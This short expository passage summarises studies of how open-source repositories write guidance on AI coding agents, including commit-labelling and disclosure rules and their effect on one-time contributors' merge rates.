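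Gao and colleagues looked at contribution guides and similar files from 145 repositories that mentioned agents in some way, and found guidance on using them in only 19. One project asked contributors to begin the commit message with "AI:", and another required a person to write certain files with minimal help from a model. Of the 15 projects that had guidance before their first AI-assisted pull request, only one updated any of these documents afterwards, and it did not change the guidance on AI.

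Disclosure rules depend on honesty, and stricter rules can burden contributors who did their own work. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories in which, as AI contributions increased, one-time contributors' merge rate fell about 18% below what the researchers would otherwise have expected. Some of those contributors were presumably beginners who had done the work themselves. Reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said they paid more attention to a newcomer's participation in the current review than to the newcomer's profile. A beginner can meet that standard by answering questions about the code, whether or not an agent helped write it.
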